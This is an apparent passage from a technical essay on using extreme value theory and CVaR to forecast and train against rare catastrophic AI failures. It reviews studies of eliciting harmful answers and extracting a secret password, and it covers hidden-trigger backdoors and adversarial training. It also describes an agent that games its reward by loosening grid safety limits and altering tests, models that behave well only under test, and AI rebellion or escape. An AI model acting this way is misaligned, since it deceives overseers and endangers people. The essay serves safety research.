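Suppose the threshold u is 10, the scale is 5, and 1% of losses exceed u. When α is one in a million, P(L > u)/α is 10,000. With ξ = 0.1, the VaR is 10 + 50 × (10,000^0.1 − 1), or about 86. With ξ = 0.5, it is 10 + 10 × (100 − 1) = 1,000.

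| Shape ξ | VaR at one in 1,000 | VaR at one in a million | CVaR at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 19 | 31 | 32 |
| 0 | 22 | 56 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The four tails are fairly similar at one in 1,000, where a developer might have data, but differ by a factor of more than 30 at one in a million. A test set of 10,000 cases gives 100 excesses. If the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is 0.1, its standard error is then about (1 + ξ)/√100, or 0.11, so the estimate is compatible with values from about −0.1 to 0.3. Even if the scale is exactly 5, the VaR at one in a million could be anywhere from 40 to about 260.

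The fitting method can add its own error. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the method of moments, which calculates both parameters from the mean and variance of the excesses:

ξ = (1 − mean²/variance)/2

σ = mean × (1 − ξ)

A mean of 5.56 and a variance of 38.6 give ξ = 0.1 and σ = 5. But this estimate of ξ is always below 0.5. If the true ξ is 0.7, the method underestimates the tail, and the error grows as the developer extrapolates further.

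The threshold must be high enough for the Pareto approximation to hold but low enough to leave enough excesses for a reliable fit. To check the choice, the developer can refit with several thresholds. Above a suitable one, the estimated shape parameter ξ should stay about the same, apart from noise. If it keeps drifting, the extrapolation isn't reliable. The developer can also fit the tail on a tenth of the data and compare the fit's predictions with the rest of the data.

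### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory (EVT) to forecast how often a language model will misbehave across many more prompts than its developer can test. They assigned each prompt an elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal on every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, which the refusals alone would not reveal.

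The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, either from the probabilities the model gives to the words of a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). It increases with p and can take any value, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above each one.
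4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The result estimates the VaR of the elicitation probability at α = 1/n, with the tail taken over prompts. A straight line corresponds to a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 0, so the method assumes the tail's shape and estimates only the level and slope. Under this assumption, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities above one in 100 million, and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. Here −log p halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast elicitation probability is 1% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10% for the worst of 100,000.

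In the main experiments, for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against up to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of the ten highest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of 10.

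| Quantity forecast | Error, ten highest scores | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 100 prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for any single decision. Still, 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of 10 of the truth, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The last row reached up to 500,000 prompts, which the researchers simulated by redrawing from the 100,000 they had. At that scale, even if each prompt has only a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is above 99%.

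The first and last rows of the table use the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and the middle two use the probability of its most informative word, given the words before it. A real attacker would accept any useful answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telling keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17 and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. Another experiment tested forecasts of whether any of thousands of system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, and the average error was 0.05. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

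The forecast uses only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. A developer can see this by splitting the test prompts at random and forecasting from each part. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000 or tested users whose prompts differ from the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks the assumption that test prompts and user prompts come from the same distribution.

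### When the test set misses a kind of failure

A forecast can also be wrong when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. One part depends only on the number of scores fitted and how far the line extends, and it makes the forecast too high on average. This agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A second part depends on whether the tail curves away from a straight line. The dangerous part appears when the test set happens to include no example of a rare failure mode that will occur in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

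In their illustration of a model told to keep a password secret, the line predicted a 35% probability that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would extract it, but the true figure was 93%. The test prompts show no sign of the problem because they lack the prompts that would reveal it. Finding it requires a larger sample or a separate search for unusual failures. The researchers also examined four measures, including toxicity and answer length, on a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between measures and sample sizes.

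Even if a forecast of the 1-in-n level is exactly right, the worst of n prompts will exceed it about 63% of the time. To get a level that the worst prompt has a 95% chance of staying under, the developer should extend the line to about 20 times the planned number of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its failures are predictable. The training loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores of the worst prompts in a larger set, and the gradient passes through both the forecast and the actual scores. Used alone, this loss can make a model worse. In the password illustration, the forecast after training was 97.8%, close to the true 98.3%, but the worst prompt had become more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every update that would raise the risk on any prompt, and add a penalty for changing the model's ordinary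 behaviour.

They tested this on the password task with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, over ten training runs. The method cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. Ordinary fine-tuning to keep the password secret and recalibrating the forecast each cut it by a factor of less than 20. The method lowered the probability of a leak about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it changed the model's other answers far less.

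The second test used a small grid where an agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts were dense with traps, so a test set usually contained none of them, while a deployment contained about three. The new loss reduced the forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers also recalibrated each forecast, the new loss reduced the error 52-fold and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it 26-fold. The worst-case shortfall from the best possible return fell by a factor of 3.5.

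In both tests, the training data included the rare failure mode. Developers can train on such examples when they have them, but they most need the forecast for failures nobody has thought of. The held-out passwords and layouts came from the same mixture as the training ones, so the experiments don't show whether the forecast improves for a new kind of failure.

### Searching for rare inputs, or modelling the activations

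Forecasts like these need prompts on which the behaviour occurs often enough to measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a harder case, in which the model is deterministic and a random input triggers a given output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The output was one chosen token. The experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal digits. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect the token to appear in random samples. The researchers ran the model 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities.

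Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for the change. If the triggering inputs are 100,000 times more likely under the new distribution, and the output then occurs in 10% of draws, the estimate is 10% divided by 100,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton have two versions of the method. One changes the probability of each input token separately, using the gradient of the model's score for the output token. The other moves from one whole input to another by replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

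Activation extrapolation needs no input that triggers the output. It uses the model's final activations, the numbers from which the model computes a score for every token. The better of its two versions splits each activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the chosen token and a remainder. It then treats these as independent and pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors, and the method calculates the share that would produce the token.

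Both versions of importance sampling beat the pairing method, which beat a simple fit of a normal distribution. That fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The version that changes tokens separately was best on the smallest models, and the walk was best on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Importance sampling fails when the search finds no trigger. It then gives an estimate of exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for good news.

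Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why the organisation, where Wu and Hilton did their work, still pursues the approach that performed worse. Red teams already search for bad inputs, and adversarial training trains the model on the inputs they find, but neither helps if a catastrophic input is too rare to find. The model's structure may still show that the catastrophe is possible. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it has 20 features at once, each active in 1% of cases. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which can be calculated without finding an example.

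The centre's proposed method follows a distribution through the network:

1. Describe the inputs by a distribution that gives every possible catastrophic input at least a tiny probability.
2. Approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations, for example by a normal distribution with the same means and covariances.
3. Repeat for each further layer, starting from the previous approximation.
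4. Treat a detector of catastrophes as the final layers, and read off the probability of an alarm.

A developer could then train the network to lower this probability, which might remove failures that no red team has found. The centre reported that these methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. It also did not know how to build the detector. Approximations that fit the typical activations can leave out a feature that matters only in disasters, because it contributes almost nothing to the average fit. Assuming independence can also make the estimate wrong. If the 20 features always occur together, the true probability in the example is 1%.

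Wu and Hilton give a case where modelling must work better than searching for inputs. When a network computes a cryptographic hash, the probability of any particular output is easy to state because the outputs behave like random numbers, but finding an input that produces that output is computationally infeasible. It is unknown whether dangerous behaviour in language models is like this.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

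Wu and Hilton's ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss is p/q − log(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, which suits someone worried about missing failures. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid this, they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

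Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this with a loss that stays finite at zero. It is still a proper score, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest loss. An adjustable exponent sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At 1.5, the loss is about the same for an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor, and at 2 it nearly equals Wu and Hilton's.

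They also proposed a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, and draw a population of artificial activations from it.
2. Score each one by how far the chosen token's score is above the best of the others. The model produces the token when this margin is positive.
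3. Set a level that only part of the population reaches. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy by small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
5. Raise the level and repeat until it reaches zero. Multiply the shares that survived.

If half the population survives each level, 20 levels reach events with a probability of about one in a million, without the population having to contain such an event by chance.

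Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's three models and eight distributions, with 256 tokens for each. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the pairing method beat splitting because it usually overestimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Its earlier lead therefore came partly from the adjustment that used the true answers.

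The choice between the two activation methods depends on how the estimates will be used. A developer deciding whether to release a system may prefer estimates that err on the high side, while one dividing a limited testing budget between many possible failures would rather have estimates centred on the truth. Splitting gave more scattered estimates than pairing, though. Across the estimators, the errors for different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so a single estimate can be far off. Splitting's worst underestimates were for inputs made of hexadecimal digits, where the fitted distribution had the wrong tail. A developer can detect this problem by changing the assumed heaviness of the tail and checking whether the estimate moves. The sampled activations may also not correspond to any text that someone could type.

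For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a sample of 4.3 billion inputs contains only about four occurrences. The benchmark probability estimated from that sample therefore has a standard error of nearly 50% of its value.

All of these experiments estimate the probability of a single token in a tiny model, and a developer could block that token. Parulekar and Liu describe two extensions from 2026. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful full-length answer to a fixed prompt. They sample from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers and then correct for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than drawing from the original model. Wilson Wu and co-authors at the Alignment Research Center estimate the average output of wide random networks without any samples, and their method can beat sampling even for rare events. That is a success for the centre's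 approach, but the networks are untrained and their inputs follow a normal distribution.

### Training on an extrapolated tail

A developer can also put the fitted tail into the training objective, so that moderately bad episodes help to estimate how the policy would do in much worse ones. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a cost constraint. Their algorithm, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed the average cost, and requires

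average cost + chosen quantile of the fitted excesses ≤ limit

Suppose the average is 10 and the excesses have a scale of 5 and a shape of 0.1. The 90% quantile of the excesses is 12.9, so the constrained value is 22.9, which is within a limit of 25. EVO also replays experiences with unusually high costs or rewards more often.

Gao and colleagues trained robots on navigation and running tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, using six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. EVO quickly reached the limit and stayed under it, and it earned rewards comparable to those of constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average cost. CPO exceeded the limit on one navigation task. WCSAC, which fits a normal distribution to the costs, exceeded it on a circling task and a running task. EVO stayed under the limit on one task with 10 samples for the fit, and on another once it had more than 20.

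These results don't yet show control of the tail. The learning curves plot the average cost, and the guarantee of strict compliance is also about the average. EVO in effect applies a tighter limit to the average, which alone would lower the curves. The average is also a low threshold for EVT. Nearly half of the episodes may exceed it, while the Pareto approximation is only justified far out in the tail. With 20 excesses and a true shape of 0.1, the estimated shape has a standard error of about 0.25.

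Another problem is how EVO reuses old episodes. It multiplies each old cost by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This gives the right average but not the right distribution. An episode that cost 10 can enter the fit as 30, even if no episode ever cost that much. Giving the episode three times the weight instead would keep its cost at 10. To test the extrapolated limit, a developer can run the finished policy for many new episodes and count how many cost more than the limit. In the example above, if the fit is right, 10% of the episodes that cost more than the average should exceed the limit.

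Davar, Godin and Garrido (2025) used EVT to minimise CVaR itself, in *Catastrophic-Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Extreme-Value-Theory-Based Policy Gradients*. As Pérez Mendoza and Godin describe the method, each update runs a batch of episodes, picks a threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, fits the tail by the method of moments and calculates the CVaR from the formula above. It finds the gradient by changing one policy parameter at a time and recalculating the CVaR. This is practical for a policy with a few parameters, but the neural network in the later paper has nearly 10,000, so each step would need nearly 10,000 extra CVaR calculations.

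Pérez Mendoza and Godin compute the whole gradient by automatic differentiation, holding the threshold fixed. If the tests reject the Pareto fit at every threshold, the algorithm uses the sample CVaR for that step. On a problem with a known solution, with α = 0.01 and 2,000 samples per step, the method brought both parameters within about 0.01 of their best values after 100 steps. The parameters followed a similar path when trained on the sample CVaR.

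In the main test, a bank has sold an option that lets the buyer purchase a share at 140 after 63 trading days. The share now costs 100. The bank usually pays nothing, but in about one in 40 simulated paths the price jumps, usually upwards. A network decides each day how many shares to hold as protection, and the loss is what remains uncovered at the end. The researchers trained the network at α = 0.001, once on the sample CVaR and once on the extrapolated one. They tested both versions on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths chosen because the option's final payout was in the top 0.1%.

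| Loss | Ordinary paths, sample CVaR | Ordinary paths, extrapolated | Extreme paths, sample CVaR | Extreme paths, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, the extrapolated objective reduced the mean loss by 43% without raising it on ordinary paths. The advantage persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. But the objective was the CVaR at α = 0.001, and the two networks had about the same validation CVaR after 20 of the 50 training passes. Because CVaR is the largest average loss over any 0.1% of paths, a lower average loss on the paths with the largest payouts doesn't imply a lower CVaR. The worst losses can occur on other paths, for example where the network holds too many shares and the price falls. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also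 warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

Training on a fitted tail can also lower the extrapolated CVaR without reducing the real tail risk. The optimiser lowers the estimate by changing the excesses that occur in training, and it may make them smaller or more regular while a failure that never occurred in training remains possible. The goodness-of-fit test can't detect this, because the observed excesses may follow a Pareto distribution perfectly. A developer can compare the extrapolated CVaR with a direct estimate from a much larger set of new episodes, at the smallest α that the set supports. If the direct estimate is well above the extrapolated one, training has lowered the estimate without a matching reduction in tail risk.

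## Whether tail objectives reach catastrophic failures of advanced AI

A bank that hedges one option badly takes a loss and can retrain its model before it sells the next one. People who worry about advanced AI, by contrast, fear that a system with access to money, computers or weapons might cause irreversible harm within a few actions. A low average loss gives little assurance against such a failure, and a low CVaR may not give much more.

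### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes when good average performance is enough. Stakes are low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so they can collect data on bad behaviour and retrain the system before the damage adds up. In his formal version, the goal is a total value within a constant times ρk√T of what a system that does what people want would achieve. Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can change the total value, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results.

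Suppose ρ is 1, each decision is worth up to 1, and k is 100. After a million decisions, the shortfall is around 100,000, or 10% of the total value. After 100 million decisions, it is around a million, or 1%. But if one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound no longer rules out a catastrophe. The bound holds for convex losses, and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks.

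Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to accept even once. Avoiding catastrophes is a weaker requirement than performing well on every input, because the system may give useless answers in strange situations as long as it never does anything catastrophic.

CVaR suits harms that are too serious to average with ordinary outcomes but that people can recover from, such as a delivery robot's collisions.

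### One request in a billion

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them made ten requests a week, a failure that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about 12 times a week.

At α = 0.01, a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ makes up one ten-millionth of the tail (10⁻⁹ divided by 10⁻²). To add as much to the CVaR as all the other tail cases together, it must have a loss about ten million times their average.

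| Objective | Weight of the failure | Loss needed to match the rest of the tail | Requests per tail case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | One in a billion | 1 billion times | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | One in 50 million | 50 million times | 20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | One in 10 million | 10 million times | 100 |
| CVaR, α = one in a million | One in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 million |
| CVaR, α = one in a billion | The whole tail | Any | 1 billion |

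A developer may well think that a disaster is ten million times worse than a rude answer, and score it that way. Most of the emphasis on the disaster then comes from the score, because CVaR multiplies the weight of a failure by at most 1/α, here 100. The scores in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier differ by about ten.

Training also has to encounter the failure. A run of 10,000 batches with 128 answers each produces 1.28 million answers, so about one run in 780 would include it. The batch containing it would have a gradient millions of times larger than usual, and the resulting step would wreck the model unless the developer caps the size of gradients, as most do. The cap would remove nearly all of the extra emphasis on the failure. Lowering α to one in a billion removes the need for an enormous score, but estimating that CVaR to within a tenth of the range of losses takes about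 100 billion scored cases, more than eight weeks of all the requests.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Suppose the developer wants less than a 1% chance of any such failure in a year, or 624 billion requests. The failure rate must then be below about 1.6 in 100 trillion. If n independent tests show no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the developer needs 300 years' worth of requests without a failure. If the developer instead uses a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of a failure in the next m requests after those n tests is m/(n + m + 1), which still requires about 99 years' worth.

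The objective could instead take the tail over whole deployments, since people would experience an irreversible disaster at that level. A week of use would then contain the failure with a probability above 99.999%, so any tail objective would include it. But this would require running something like a thousand deployments and training on the worst ten, which nobody can do.

### What the sample leaves out

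Some failures would be missing from the data even if the developer collected billions of cases. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the podcast host Filan quotes an example of a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits. A hash is a string of bits that looks random but depends only on the text, so training on similar texts does not help predict which one triggers the failure.

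At 12 billion requests a week, such an input would turn up by chance about once in 100 trillion weeks, although the example describes these inputs as common enough to appear in a large deployment. If the example required 36 zero bits instead, one would turn up about every six weeks, and a test set of a million requests would still almost certainly contain none.

Other failures occur only under conditions that don't exist during training, such as access to a new tool or control of a real bank account, and CVaR training can't give weight to cases that aren't in the data. Developers often must leave these conditions out. As *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize …* points out, they can't train a system in settings where misbehaviour would do serious harm, so they have to hope that what it learned in controlled settings carries over.

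A third problem is harm that accumulates in small steps. In Christiano's account, low-stakes decisions can be dangerous if a situation deteriorates through thousands of changes that people can't understand. If each change has a small loss, none enters the tail of a CVaR taken over decisions. A longer unit, such as a month of the system's work, would catch the harm only if someone could recognise it at the end of the month. Any harm that the scorer misses also stays out of the tail, as with reward models for chatbots. And if a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave well in every case the developer scores, and then even a precise estimate of the tail would not show how it behaves after release.

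### Disasters with a good score

The most troubling case is an agent that causes a disaster because the disaster scores well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that optimise a score that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Until the blackout comes, the measured loss is unusually low, so CVaR training, which acts only on the highest measured losses, does not correct the agent's behaviour.

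The paper proves how much a designer would have to tell such an agent to make it safe. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which is the designer's imperfect description of what they want. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true rewards:

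information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ q)

Here p is the largest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The quantity q is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated objective as well as possible, plus half its standard deviation. KL(V ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V and q.

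The simplest version of the proof divides the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which is reachable. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest score in nearly every group, and each additional group requires more information.

With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. If p is one in a trillion, it is about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent, because writing down a single outcome, a full log of future prompts and data, might take terabytes. But the designer only needs to pick out some safe outcome, which takes about ten bits if one in 1,000 is safe.

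The theorem also assumes that the agent can't use the true reward of one outcome to predict that of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, so p becomes the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, assuming that similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable. That seems too pessimistic for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody has altered the tests", which a capable agent could nearly always reach. For such groups, the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem therefore identifies conditions that would make a safe objective hard to specify, but it doesn't show that real objectives meet those conditions.

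The theorem covers only agents that maximise an average, so it doesn't rule out making the agent safe by having it minimise the CVaR of its proxy loss. But this change would not help in a deterministic environment that the agent knows. Each policy there leads to one certain outcome, and the CVaR at any α equals the loss of that outcome, so an agent that minimises CVaR ranks all policies the same way as one that maximises the average.

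In this model, acting at random is safe, and the danger comes from competence. The paper therefore also considers an agent kept close to simple behaviour by a KL penalty, like the one in RLHF. It proves that, under a mild condition and for any limit on the information, some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than the best uninformed behaviour, but the proof doesn't identify that strength. The results concern agents that explicitly optimise a fixed objective. The paper acknowledges that deployed models with frozen parameters don't do this, though some may behave as if they did.

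### What tail training can reach

Much dangerous behaviour is far more common than one in a billion. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that it had seen unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The sample is small, but even a rate of about 5%, the low end of the plausible range, is high enough to train on. At the observed rate, a batch of 128 runs would contain about ten such cases. If evaluators score how serious each action was, instead of only flagging it, CVaR training can concentrate on the worst ones.

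Training on these cases may also reduce failures that never appear in the data. Suppose one in 10,000 unsanctioned actions leads to a disaster, and the same tendency produces all of these actions. Making unsanctioned actions 100 times rarer would then make disasters 100 times rarer too. But if the disasters have a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger, they may remain just as frequent.

There is some evidence for both possibilities. RePULSe kept reducing the probability of offensive words after ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled, but it needed its second model to keep finding examples. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, however, nothing in the ordinary prompts indicated that a rare and more dangerous kind of prompt existed.

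The closest evidence on severity comes from a 2026 study by Zhang and co-workers, summarised in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). Language models fine-tuned on cautious choices between small gambles also became more cautious about astronomically large ones, but the caution carried over only partially. The choices were hypothetical, and the training used worked examples instead of CVaR. A developer could test whether CVaR training carries over in the same way by removing the most serious failures from the training data, training on the tail of what remains, and measuring how often the serious failures occur.

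### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for rare failures, developers can look for them through adversarial training, with a person or another model as the adversary.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried it on a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued fan-fiction stories, and a continuation counted as a failure if it introduced a new injury. A classifier checked each continuation, and the system kept drawing new ones until one passed. The training went roughly as follows:

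1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier failed to notice. They could see its score, so they knew when they were getting closer.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these and other examples, and people checked the paraphrases that the classifier had passed as safe.
3. Other contractors used a software tool that helped them rewrite a text until it fooled the classifier.
4. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples.

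Before adversarial training, the filter with a strict threshold had already cut the rate of injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, with little loss in text quality. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to this rate, which was already close to the lowest the researchers could measure. It did roughly double the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, and the failures that remained were less blatant.

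Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The researchers had hoped for several more nines of reliability, and he thought other kinds of attack would probably still work. Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and that it fell short. At 12 billion requests a week, a failure rate of 0.003% would mean 360,000 failures.

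Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* explains in more general terms what such a search would have to achieve. A judge, such as a human reviewer, can label the record of any episode as catastrophic or not, even if the developer made the record up. Training can therefore use disasters that never happened. The label requires a terrible decision by the agent and observations that it could reasonably have been expected to handle. In principle, the developer can then make any competent learning algorithm safe before each real episode:

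1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, let the agent act for one episode in the real world.

The penalty of −1 is no larger than the range of ordinary rewards, which run from 0 to 1. The search makes the disaster common in the training data, so its penalty does not need to be ten million times larger.

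Step 1 is the obstacle, because an environment that sends just 100 yes-or-no signals has about 10³⁰ possible sequences to search. Christiano's practical version replaces the full search with a second model, the adversary, which acts as the environment and earns a reward of +1 for each catastrophe it causes. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This is safe only if real episodes can't produce a failure that the adversary missed. Suppose that each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before it, starting at two seconds. The adversary would need 34 years to find the 30th, but millions of users may find it in a week. Christiano doubts that the method can work alone.

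A reply to the post points out that if the environment can do anything, and the judge looks only at what happens, then some environment produces a disaster whatever the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess whether the agent's own actions were knowingly dangerous, or the developer has to limit what the environment can do.

*Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, quantifies how much it helps to know roughly which inputs are dangerous. The learner chooses between policies by their reward minus their risk divided by a tolerance τ, such as one in a billion. If it samples inputs as they occur in deployment, the number of samples it needs grows with 1/τ, because dangerous inputs are rare. It can instead sample from a guessed distribution of dangerous inputs, which must give every input at least 1/a of its probability under the true distribution of dangerous inputs.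 The number of samples then depends on a instead of τ. It grows with a² in the proof, though a comment on the post suggests that the square is unnecessary. For a = 1,000 and τ of one in a billion, the factor is a million instead of at least a billion.

CVaR training gets no such benefit unless the developer also changes the sampling, as CeSoR did in the maze by making the guard more common. In the maze, the developer knew that the guard was the danger. *Online Learning 2* concedes that finding a good guess for every policy and every input may be very difficult. It also assumes that failures during training are harmless, which stops being true if the system can escape its simulation.

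Relaxed adversarial training reduces the burden on the adversary, which no longer has to produce the dangerous input but only describe it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A model might misbehave only when its input contains those factors, and no adversary could write such an input today. But an adversary could describe it, and a tool that examines the model's internals might be able to tell what the model would do. The developer would then train against an estimate such as

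probability that the description fits a real input × probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does

If the factors appear together in one request in ten billion and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the estimated probability of misbehavior is 9 in 100 billion. Training can lower this estimate without waiting for the event to occur. Like the Alignment Research Center's proposal to follow a distribution through a network, this approach depends on reliable tools for reading a model's internals. It also has the same problem as learned scorers, since the model may learn to look acceptable to the tool without becoming so. The descriptions of the factors also need limits, because "an input that would make the model misbehave" fits every model with a flaw and would be useless as a training target.

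### Agents that are themselves risk-averse

Training with a cautious objective doesn't necessarily produce a cautious agent. CVaR training makes outcomes that the developer scores as bad less common or less severe, but it doesn't determine how much risk the agent would take to pursue goals of its own.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training for the second kind of caution in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value, so that a system prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, under which the value of wealth w is

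u(w) = 1 − e^(−cw)

where a larger c means more caution. An agent that maximises the average of u chooses the gamble with the lowest tilted risk, with γ = c and losses measured in dollars. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to it at c = 0.01.

Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would honour a promised payment. Since its utility from x dollars, u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x), never exceeds 1, the expected utility of rebellion is at most 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. A risk-neutral agent would demand about 98% of the wealth it could gain by rebelling, since it values a 51% chance of that amount as much as a 50% chance of all of it.

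An agent that maximised the CVaR of its own resources would behave differently:

| Agent maximises | 51% chance of being paid $394 | 99% chance of being paid $394 |
|---|---|---|
| Average resources | Rebels | Rebels |
| CVaR of resources, α = 0.05 | Indifferent | Cooperates |
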